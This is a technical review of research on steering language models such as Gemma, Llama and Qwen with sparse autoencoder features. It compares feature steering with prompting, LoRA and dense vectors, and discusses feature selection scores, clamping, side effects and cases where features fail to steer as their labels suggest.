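When each rating is 0, 1 or 2, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every score above zero is at least 1, so the share of answers that scored above zero can't exceed the average score. If a method averages 0.165, at most 16.5% of its answers scored above zero.

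### Results by method and layer

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Dense steering vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
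| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the request. Instead of fine-tuning the whole model, LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. The team ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model. Each dense steering vector comes from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The team's own method, ReFT-r1, uses the same texts to learn one direction per concept, training it both to detect the concept and to produce it.

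SAE features did badly, and at least 83% of the answers steered with them scored zero. On the 9-billion-parameter model, by contrast, at least 53% of the prompted answers scored above zero. The dense vectors did better than the features on average, mainly at the earlier layer of each model. But when the team compared them on each concept and counted ties as half a win, the dense vector won only 59% of the time. Other ways of computing a direction from labelled texts did worse than the SAE features, including a linear classifier (0.098) and the main direction of variation among texts with the concept (0.105).

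ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction to the residual stream at one layer, but it scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. This suggests that the features' low scores are not simply due to the weakness of steering with one direction. Better directions therefore exist at these layers, and the SAE either did not learn them or learned them under a different label from the one the team used. ReFT-r1 had the advantage of training on examples of the desired output, whereas an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations.

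For every method that adds a direction, the instruction rating fell steadily as the steering strength increased. The concept rating mostly kept rising in the later layers. In the earlier layers, it rose and then fell, so beyond some strength, steering harder lowered both ratings.

### Does the score rise with model size?

SAE features steer the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models about equally well, with average scores over two layers of 0.164 and 0.166. The larger model scores slightly higher at the earlier layer and lower at the later one. At layer 20, it scores 0.191 and the smaller model scores 0.151, but that layer is near the middle of the larger model and late in the smaller one.

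Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07 over the same increase in model size, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. Prompting, the simplest alternative to feature steering on this benchmark, scored 4.4 times as high as the SAE features on the smaller model and 6.5 times as high on the larger one.

This is weak evidence about the effect of model size alone, because the larger model also had wider dictionaries. A benefit from the larger model could have cancelled out harm from the wider dictionaries, or the reverse. The concepts changed too, since each SAE has its own labels. The prompting scores give some idea of how much that matters. Prompting does not depend on a layer, but its scores on the smaller model still differ by 0.03 between the two sets of concepts. The SAE scores differ between layers by 0.03 and 0.05, so I would not read much into the small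 differences among them.

Wu and colleagues report that average detection scores for features chosen by their labels fell from 0.745 on the smaller model to 0.645 on the larger one, where 0.5 is chance. The average barely changed, from 0.918 to 0.916, when features were chosen as the best detectors of each concept. The larger model's SAEs evidently contained good detectors for these concepts, but choosing features by their published labels found them less often. One possible reason is that features in a wider dictionary are narrower than their labels suggest, and so stay inactive on many texts that fit the label. AxBench can't confirm this because it never varies the width alone.

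### What the labels do to the comparison

AxBench gives SAEs one advantage by taking its concepts from the SAE's own labels. Someone who starts with their own concept may find that no feature represents it, and the benchmark never includes such cases.

But the labels are often poor or strange. One from the team's larger released set is "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues", which is hard to work naturally into an answer about choosing a school. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that the low scores partly reflect this. An awkward label makes the task harder for prompting too, but a wrong label harms only the SAE. The prompted model can follow the label whether or not it describes the feature, while the steered model is judged on a concept that its feature may not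 represent.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply to AxBench in which they replaced the labels. Their source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They used eleven forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag:

1. For each post, compute the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active.
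2. Predict that the post has the tag if this fraction exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold that works best.
3. Score the match between predictions and tags, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts.
4. Discard pairs in which the feature has a low output score, an estimate of its direct effect on the model's output.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum.

The match score is a version of F1, a standard measure that combines precision with coverage:

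F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + c·FP + FN)

TP counts the tagged posts the feature picks out, FN counts the tagged posts it misses, and FP counts the untagged posts it picks out. In ordinary F1, c is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen adjust c for how common the tag is, and with their settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. A false positive then counts ten times as much as a miss, which favours specific features over those that cover every instance. It also raises the threshold, so a post matches only if the topic runs through much of it rather than coming up once.

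They then clamped each chosen feature in Gemma-2-9B at 20 strengths and rated the answers as in AxBench, but with 20 requests per feature instead of ten. They repeatedly split these requests, using 15 to choose the strength and the other five to score it. On several of the forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6 on this model, which is more than three times the original SAE score. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still scored higher than feature steering.

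The gap between steering and prompting mostly disappeared when only the concept rating was counted. The steered model usually talked about the labelled topic, so most of the difference between the methods must come from damage to fluency or to the answer itself. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which they think makes it less useful in products than in research.

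The method was tuned on one layer and seven of the forums, and the results held up on another layer and the remaining four forums, so overfitting probably doesn't explain them.

### Which changes made the difference?

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several parts of the procedure at once and tested some of them separately. They show these results in charts without exact values.

| Change | Tested separately? | Result |
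|---|---|---|
| Sparser SAEs | Yes | Little effect |
| Filter by output score | Yes | Modest improvement |
| Choice of features | Yes, with the old labels | Better than random features |
| New labels | Only in combination | Prompting improved as well |
| Strength chosen for each feature | No | – |
| Clamping instead of adding | No | – |

The choice of features seems to matter most among the changes that were tested separately. Features that closely matched a tag steered better than random ones, even with their old Neuronpedia labels and without the filter. This is encouraging for interpretability because the matching step uses only the features' activations, not their effects on the output.

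Some of the improvement comes from an easier task, since "baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than most of Neuronpedia's labels. The improvement in prompting gives a rough idea of how much this helps.

Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used a single strength for all features, and they present choosing one for each feature as an important difference. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose AxBench's strength independently for every concept. If so, the only real difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on more answers. With five answers, most of them scoring zero, AxBench's choice of strength must have been close to arbitrary for many concepts. However, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely consistent with AxBench. If they used the same search over strengths for these features,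 neither that search nor clamping can explain much of the improvement.

The two studies also measure different things, so their results can both be true. AxBench estimates that a randomly chosen labelled feature steers badly, while the reply estimates that a few hundred of the best-matched features, out of 131,000 per layer, steer fairly well. The reply's result helps someone who needs a particular concept only if a feature for that concept is among those that steer well.

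Both depend on a language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature labelled "training" and asked the model to draw a house in text characters, it built the house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some of the scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge is biased towards one steering method over another.

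### Steering with sets of features

All of these experiments steered with one feature at a time. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) combined many features into a single vector and often beat prompting, although on a different kind of task.

The method starts from how often each feature is active in two sets of text: a target set with the desired property and a starting set that represents the model before steering. If feature i is active on a fraction p of one set and q of the other, the difference between them is

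jᵢ = H((p + q)/2) − ½·H(p) − ½·H(q)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the feature is equally common in both sets. It reaches its maximum of one bit when the feature is always active in one and never in the other. The aim is to find a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the total over all features as small as possible.

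Morise estimates the effect of a candidate vector by passing it back through the SAE's encoder, without generating any text. The algorithm adds features to the vector one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the total. It skips any feature that would move the activations further from those in general text than a set limit, called the budget.

In the test, the model wrote one question about a debate topic. The prompt did not say what kind of question to write, and steering had to produce one of seven kinds. Qwen 3.6-27B, a language model, classified each question and rated its form and fluency from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of questions of the intended kind over 200 topics for Gemma-2-9B, steered with 100 Gemma Scope features at a time. It includes only settings that kept the form rating at 4.9 or higher.

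| Kind of question | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.975 |
| Causes or background | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.640 | 0.925 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.955 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Evidence or examples | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.910 |

At layer 31, steering beat prompting on five of the seven kinds. These results are much better than any in AxBench, and the text stayed fluent. But the comparison favours steering in several ways.

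- Each steering score is the best result from 34 combinations of strength and budget, apparently chosen on the same 200 topics. There is one prompting score per kind.
- Morise built each vector from at least 10,000 example questions, and had used Qwen 3.6-27B, the later judge, to filter them. The vectors could therefore pick up the judge's own idea of a "scope" question, while the prompt had to convey it in words.
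- Much of the average advantage comes from scope questions, where prompting reached only 0.255. A score that low suggests that the prompted model and the judge understood the category differently.

Results were more mixed on Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE that Morise trained. Steering did better than prompting on questions about evidence (0.850 against 0.545) but much worse on questions about causes (0.440 against 0.855). The two models are nearly the same size and have different SAEs, so comparing them does not show how scale affects steering.

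A simpler method, which ranks features by how much their average activation differs between the sets, came fairly close to the new method on Gemma. At layer 31 it averaged 0.88 over the seven kinds, against 0.95 for the new method and 0.82 for prompting. The new method's success is therefore probably due more to having many features and thousands of examples than to the information theory. Morise did not include an ordinary dense steering vector in this test. I would most like to see that comparison, because a weighted sum of 100 features fitted to labelled examples already serves nearly the same purpose.

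Such a vector also loses some of what made features attractive, a readable label for what is being changed. In a separate experiment on making answers safer, Morise inspected the ten most influential features. Four were active on text obviously related to safety or refusal. The other six were mostly active on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

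Morise also added a vector at a single token to see how long its effect lasted. The change remained visible in the SAE features through the last layer, but it had little effect on the model's internal state at the next token. This suggests that steering has to continue at every token, as it does in the other experiments described here.

### Steering Llama

Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well when they applied their method with Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Others have steered Llama models of this size more successfully with different SAEs, so the model alone probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

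An early example is a chat interface that Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, made public in September 2024 and has since retired. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the interface, which let users turn features of Llama-3-8B up or down. Users could clamp a feature only to values between minus one and plus one times its maximum activation, far weaker than the factor of 10 that Templeton and colleagues used on the bridge feature.

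Goodfire trained the SAE on conversations between users and chatbots. The team also tried web text and mixtures of sources, and had the impression that features from the mixtures were often easy to interpret but much less suitable for steering. They suspect that a feature becomes interpretable early in an SAE's training but needs more data before it steers well. Llama Scope's SAEs come from the base version of Llama, before instruction training, which might help explain the failure there. But the SAEs that AxBench used for Gemma-2-2B also came from a base model and scored about as well as those from the instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter model.

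Even with the chat-trained SAE, some features steered reliably while others that looked similar had little or no effect. Many features had near-duplicates that were active on similar texts. Turning up one feature in such a group was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often meant turning down several. Goodfire gives no success rates, so these are impressions, though from people who had tried many features.

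### The Eiffel Tower Llama

The most direct attempt to repeat Golden Gate Claude on an open model is *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), a Hugging Face project to make Llama-3.1-8B talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower. Louapre found one clear feature for the tower at layer 15 of 32, with a maximum activation of 4.77.

Finding a usable strength was harder than finding the feature, because a strength high enough to bring out the tower in one answer could make another incoherent. When he added 8 times the decoder direction and asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure. At 11, the same question produced repetitive nonsense. But when he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect apart from a vague French flavour, and the model mentioned the tower only at 11.

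Louapre then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts, using AxBench's three ratings with a different judge. Steering had almost no effect below 5. Between 5 and 10, the answers began to mention the tower and their quality fell, with the sharpest change between 7 and 9. At higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5.

Residual vectors at this layer have a length of about 15, so 8.5 is a little over half the typical length. It is also 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation. Ten times the maximum, the setting for Claude's bridge feature, would be about 48, or three times the typical length. Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always gave nonsense, and he could not explain why such high factors worked for Anthropic. One possible explanation is Claude's size. Another is that the factors are multiples of the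 feature's maximum activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with Claude's residual vectors, ten times that maximum could still have been a moderate push.

### Clamping and multiple features

Louapre also compared adding 8.5 times the direction with clamping the feature at 8.5. Clamping made the model mention the tower in more answers without reducing their quality, but in AxBench, clamping scored about half as high as adding.

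In principle, adding and clamping differ only on tokens where the feature is already active. If the model has just written about the tower and the feature is at its maximum of 4.77, adding 8.5 brings the total to about 13.3, well into the range where the model broke down on other prompts. Clamping holds it at 8.5. This could explain why clamping did better, since a model stuck repeating "E E E E" no longer mentions the tower. But fluency should then improve too, and Louapre reports a clear gain only for the concept. He suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the tower, but he did not test this.

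The conflict with AxBench is unresolved. The Llama result comes from one feature at one strength, which Louapre had chosen to suit adding. AxBench covers 2,000 combinations of concept and layer, but its printed formula for clamping omits part of the encoder, so its code may have performed a different operation. Jørgensen and Hansen got good results with clamping, which at least shows that it can work on Gemma.

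A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words also made the answers more fluent, and they still mentioned the tower. Wu and colleagues decided against a repetition penalty because it doesn't resemble normal use. Some of the difference between the two projects' results may therefore come from how the model picks its words, rather than from the feature.

Louapre expected steering with several features at once to improve the results further. He found 19 that clearly represented the tower, took the eight in the middle layers and used an automatic search to set their strengths. The answers became more fluent and more relevant but mentioned the tower slightly less, so the overall score was only marginally better than with one feature. The eight features may duplicate one another, or the search may have missed the best combination, since the scores were very noisy. Duplication is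 likely because Louapre chose features that all had the same meaning, whereas Morise, who had much more success with 100 features, chose them for their combined effect.

### The tower by prompt

For comparison, Louapre prompted the unsteered model to include a reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. On 400 new requests, the prompt averaged 1.67 out of 2, while adding the feature at its best strength averaged 0.44. The feature's score is higher than those of the features in AxBench, but the model, concept and judge were all different.

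The steered model's average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. If every answer had received these ratings, the score would have been 1.0. The actual score was less than half that, because few answers rated well on all three. Many answers either mentioned the tower but were incoherent or stayed coherent but omitted the tower, as expected when the usable steering strength varies between prompts.

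Clamping and the changes to sampling improved on this. Louapre mentions that about 20% of prompts still led to at least one rating of zero, presumably with the improved settings. If so, the average must have been between 0.8 and 1.6, still below what a short instruction in the prompt achieved.

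## Why do some correctly labelled features fail to steer?

The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama was active on texts about the tower and made the model write about it when turned up to a suitable strength. Many other features are active on the texts their labels describe, but turning them up has no visible effect, or has an effect the label doesn't mention.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Turning it up while the model continued the sentence "She saw a" had no effect at moderate strength. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 worked much better. At its best strength, the model described a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

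The label "primary" is correct, but it describes a word in the model's input. The model uses this information mainly to predict what comes next. Turning the feature up affects later layers much as if "primary" had just occurred, and "school" is a reasonable continuation. Steered text will contain the labelled concept only if the feature makes the concept's own words more likely.

### The input and output scores

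Arad and colleagues propose one score for each role. For both scores, they first get a list of 20 tokens by passing the feature's decoder direction straight through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. This shortcut, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the direction would favour if no later layer changed it.

To compute the input score, they take 20 to 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are also on the list. If a feature is most active on ten different tokens and eight of them are on the list, its input score is 0.8.

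For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation on the prompt. They then look up the token from the list that the model ranks highest as its next token. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

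Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Without steering, the highest-ranked token from the list is "hair", with rank 2,000 and probability 0.00002, so P is 0.98 × 0.00002, or about 0.00002. Steering raises "hair" to rank 2 and its probability to 0.3, so P becomes 0.99998 × 0.3, or about 0.29999. The output score is about 0.30.

The weighting by rank makes almost no difference. A token at rank r can't have a probability above 1/r, so the weighting lowers P by at most 1/V, which is 0.00001 here. In practice, the output score is the rise in one token's probability at one position. A feature for honesty or a formal tone could steer well and still get a low score, because no short list of words captures its effect.

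The input score has a similar gap. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the hair feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The hair feature may still be active on a specific kind of text. A feature that is active on "curly" and favours "hair" would also have an input score of 0, even though one could label it quite accurately from its activating texts.

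### Where each role occurs

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this reverses. The pattern looks much the same in both models, and the dictionary width was about 16,000 throughout, so features in the larger model do not seem more likely to score high on both.

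A few features score high on both, but steering with them often produces words that commonly appear alongside the feature's top word. One has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it filled the text with "lenses". Another promotes "missions" and produced "statement". The team concludes that such features may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both counts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) offers a possible reason. Some decoder directions favour a coherent group of output tokens, while others mainly affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. When Liu and Deng removed a feature of the second kind, the attention they expected it to influence changed far more than when they removed a comparable feature, with median ratios from 9 to over 2,000.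 In the Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, involvement in attention peaks in the middle layers. Turning up such a feature could change which earlier words the model draws on without making any particular word more likely.

Their results on Llama also suggest that the input score would probably miss most of the features that detect input tokens in the model's early layers. Arad and colleagues build their list from the decoder direction. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn its final vectors into predictions, whereas Llama uses two different ones. In Llama's early layers, many features have encoder weights that match a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none has a decoder direction that favours a coherent group of output tokens.

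### Filtering by output score

If a low output score marks a feature that can't produce its concept, discarding such features should improve steering. Arad and colleagues first tested this by counting how often words from a feature's list appeared in 20-token continuations of 50 prompts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 words per continuation over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from favouring late layers, but discarding low-scoring features also helped among late-layer features alone, where the average without filtering was about 0.8.

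This first test is somewhat circular because it counts the same words that the output score is based on. AxBench is more independent because a judge rates each answer against a published label. The table shows AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B, using the benchmark's own concept-feature pairs.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
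| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement by comparing its filtered scores with the scores AxBench published. Compared with the team's own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement comes from the rerun, which scored higher than AxBench's published run before any filtering. The team suggests that the rerun used different requests or that the judge is unstable. At layer 31, the unexplained difference between the two unfiltered runs is three times as large as the filter's effect.

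They also conclude that filtered features are comparable with methods trained on labelled examples, such as LoRA, which averaged 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers. But LoRA's averages cover all the concepts, while the filtered average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test. Someone who needs one of the omitted concepts could still train LoRA for it.

### Ninety SAEs of the same width

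Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 50 to 820). Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on a layer near the middle of its model.

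To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which unseen texts would activate it. An SAE scores well if these predictions are usually right, so the score roughly measures whether its features can be labelled correctly. To measure steering, they ran the AxBench procedure on 100 randomly sampled features per SAE.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of SAEs by interpretability matches their ranking by steering performance. It is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the number in which it steers worse, divided by the total number of pairs. Across 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected of unrelated rankings.

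Better labels are therefore only weakly correlated with better steering. The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best-labelled features within one SAE steer better than the others, which someone choosing a feature would want to know.

### Choosing features by their effect

The same team then chose features by how much they disturb the model's next-token prediction. For the k most likely next tokens, they compute

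C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)/k

before and after turning a feature up, and keep features for which C changes most in either direction. For example, if the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then C is 1.54. If steering changes the top three probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, C rises to 2.34. (The paper describes a higher C as a flatter distribution, which is the wrong way round in this example. The selection uses only the size of the change, so this does no harm.)

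| Features chosen by | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

It is surprising that this works, because C doesn't measure which tokens become more likely. A cheese feature that made the model write about taxes would pass if its effect on the output was strong enough. Many features in these SAEs may fail to steer simply because they have little effect on the output.

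The size of the advantage over the output score is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5%, but the scores in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The difference could come from averaging percentages over individual SAEs. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

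The team found almost no correlation between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selecting features improved its steering score (τ = −0.07). They take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But a correlation with the gain doesn't show how interpretability relates to the final score. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start from higher scores, so they would still finish ahead if all the SAEs gained by the same percentage.

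These scores are also better evidence about the effect of model size than AxBench's, because the two Gemma models differ in size while the SAEs' dictionary width, architectures and training data stay the same. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, the score hardly changes without selection (0.133 to 0.142) and falls with the best selection (0.328 to 0.289). The larger model did not give more controllable features here, although 16,000 features may cover less of what it represents.

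### Sparsity and geometry

Sparsity might be a quick way to identify SAEs that are good for steering without testing their features one by one. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability predicted steering best among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. The correlation was 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and slightly negative above 500. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation for the sparsest group is clearly distinguishable from zero.

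Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found that using sparser SAEs had little effect on steering. Both results can be true, because Wang and colleagues show that interpretability is a better predictor of steering performance in sparse SAEs than in denser ones, not that sparse SAEs steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen also used an L0 of about 10, well below the range Wang and colleagues studied.

The arrangement of the decoder directions may be more informative than sparsity. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that how closely other features' directions crowd a feature's own helps predict how easily it steers. At layer 20, the rank correlation was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, both with 16,000-feature SAEs. The paper suggests that larger models develop more orderly features. But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and only 48% of the way through the larger one,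 so the two results differ in relative depth as well as model size. The method also became much less useful deep in the larger model, so depth could plausibly explain the difference.

### A label for the situation

A feature can also have a strong, coherent effect that its label doesn't describe. The clearest case is the AI-disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B. Steering against it made the model speak as a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked whether the text was breaking down. At the steering strength that produced this effect, 89% of answers contained no repeated five-word sequence and had a normally varied vocabulary, and lexical diversity was 98% of its unsteered level.

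Their example from Qwen3-1.7B is odder. A feature in that model was also labelled "AI self-disclaimer", and 87.5% of the model's unsteered answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding 500 times the feature's direction cut the share to 34%, and adding 1,000 times cut it to zero, although the label suggests that turning the feature up would produce more disclaimers. At 500, when asked whether it was sentient, the model wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Turning the feature down also reduced disclaimers, to 3% at −1,000.

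The label evidently describes when the feature is active. The model gives disclaimers when someone asks about its inner life, so a feature for introspective questions would be active on disclaimers without producing them. Turning it up might then make the model more introspective, as happened here. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the two voices a little differently, as forms one direction takes at different strengths.

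The Qwen result is much less clean than the Gemma result, because only 12 of the 96 answers at a strength of 500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short answers had flagged none of the 96 steered answers. Another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", also seemed to reverse its effect at high strength, but 89% of those answers were loops or incoherent text.

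This kind of reversal also seems uncommon. A feature for humans and art behaved much as expected. The share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at the lowest strength to 50% without steering and 99% at a strength of 500. The team screened its 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. The screen may have missed some, because Qwen's text had often degenerated by the strength at which a switch would appear.

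### Clamping hazard features

Correcting a model's mistakes is a harder test of steering than changing what it talks about. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 descriptions of patients to Qwen 2.5 7B and checked whether it identified those who needed urgent attention. It missed 79 of the 144 hazardous cases. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. The information seemed to be present in the model, but the model often failed to act on it.

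The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer and found 3,695 that were significantly associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average activation in the cases the model had got right. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections, and doubling the clamped values made no difference.

Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensate for a change made at a single layer. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because clamping random features also had no effect. The intervention may just have been too weak. Basu and colleagues clamped features to average activations, whereas Templeton and colleagues generally had to clamp them above their maximum activations to get interesting results. The SAE was also trained on only 62,662 token activations and was not very sparse, with an L0 of 1,455.

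Twenty features may also have been too few. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) steered four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Their SAE-based method made all four models safer, but robust protection often required steering tens to hundreds of features at once.

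The features that Basu and colleagues clamped may not represent hazards. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and these contain 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half are real patient messages, which contain the other 12. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would rank hazardous cases above harmless ones about 83% of the time. Some of the 3,695 features could therefore reflect the style of the invented cases.

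The count of errors is also uncertain. The team classified answers by keywords, and refining the keyword check raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so roughly half of the 79 supposed misses may have been correct.

A dense steering vector did have some effect. The team computed it from the difference between detected and missed cases and added it at layer 23. At the highest strength they tried, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and disrupted 5, while a random direction corrected 7 and disrupted 7. Strong enough steering could therefore change the model's answers on this task, which makes compensation by later layers a less likely explanation for the SAE result. A fair comparison would use the SAE features at similar strength and the same layer.

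### Demonstrations with hand-picked features

The published examples from Claude 3 Sonnet came without a success rate, and the tests on Gemma suggest that failures can be common. Even an output-score threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues chose at random. So a successful example such as the bridge feature may be quite unlike the typical feature in the same SAE.

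Hand-picking also makes it hard to compare demonstrations at different scales. The widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 2,000 times as many features as the 16,000-feature SAEs on Gemma. Someone searching the larger set has more chances to find a feature that steers impressively, even if the average feature is no more controllable.

A fairer demonstration would fix the selection rule before steering, report how many features pass it, and test those features on new prompts. The output score is convenient for selecting features because it takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. But it can't replace reading the steered text. A high output score shows that the feature can produce a word from its list, but the model might use that word in a sentence about something else, or repeat it until the answer is useless.

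## What else changes when a feature is steered?

A high output score means that a feature can produce its own words, but it doesn't measure what else the feature changes. For example, strengthening the gender bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also raised the model's age bias score. These off-target effects arise from how a vector added at one layer travels through the rest of the model.

### How a push reaches other features

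The simplest cause of side effects is overlap between decoder directions, which can't all be perpendicular. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.4 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), adding 10 units of the first also adds 4 units along the second. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan measured this overlap by averaging the absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its closest neighbours. The average over 300 features was 0.39 in GPT-2-small and 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B.

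Later layers can also use a feature's direction for something other than what its label describes. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on month names that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another feature is active on the word "say", and steering with it produced text that activated a feature for "hello". In both cases, as with the "primary" feature that produced "school", steering brought out a likely continuation of the labelled word instead of the word itself.

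Strong steering also weakens everything else the model had stored at that token, including content that doesn't overlap with the feature. This happens because the model rescales the residual vector to a roughly standard length before each layer processes it. If the vector has length 50, as in the earlier example, adding 80 units in a perpendicular direction increases its length to 94. After rescaling, the original content reaches the next layer at 53% of its usual size. Adding only 25 units leaves it at 89%. Strong steering also gives later layers a combination of inputs that may never have occurred in training.

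### A first-order approximation

Let h be the residual vector at the steered layer, and let φ(h) be the activation of some feature in a later layer. The function φ includes everything the layers in between do. For a small push of strength α along a direction d, the later activation changes by about

φ(h + αd) − φ(h) ≈ α∇φ(h)·d

The gradient ∇φ(h) points in the direction that raises the later feature fastest, and its length is the rate of increase.

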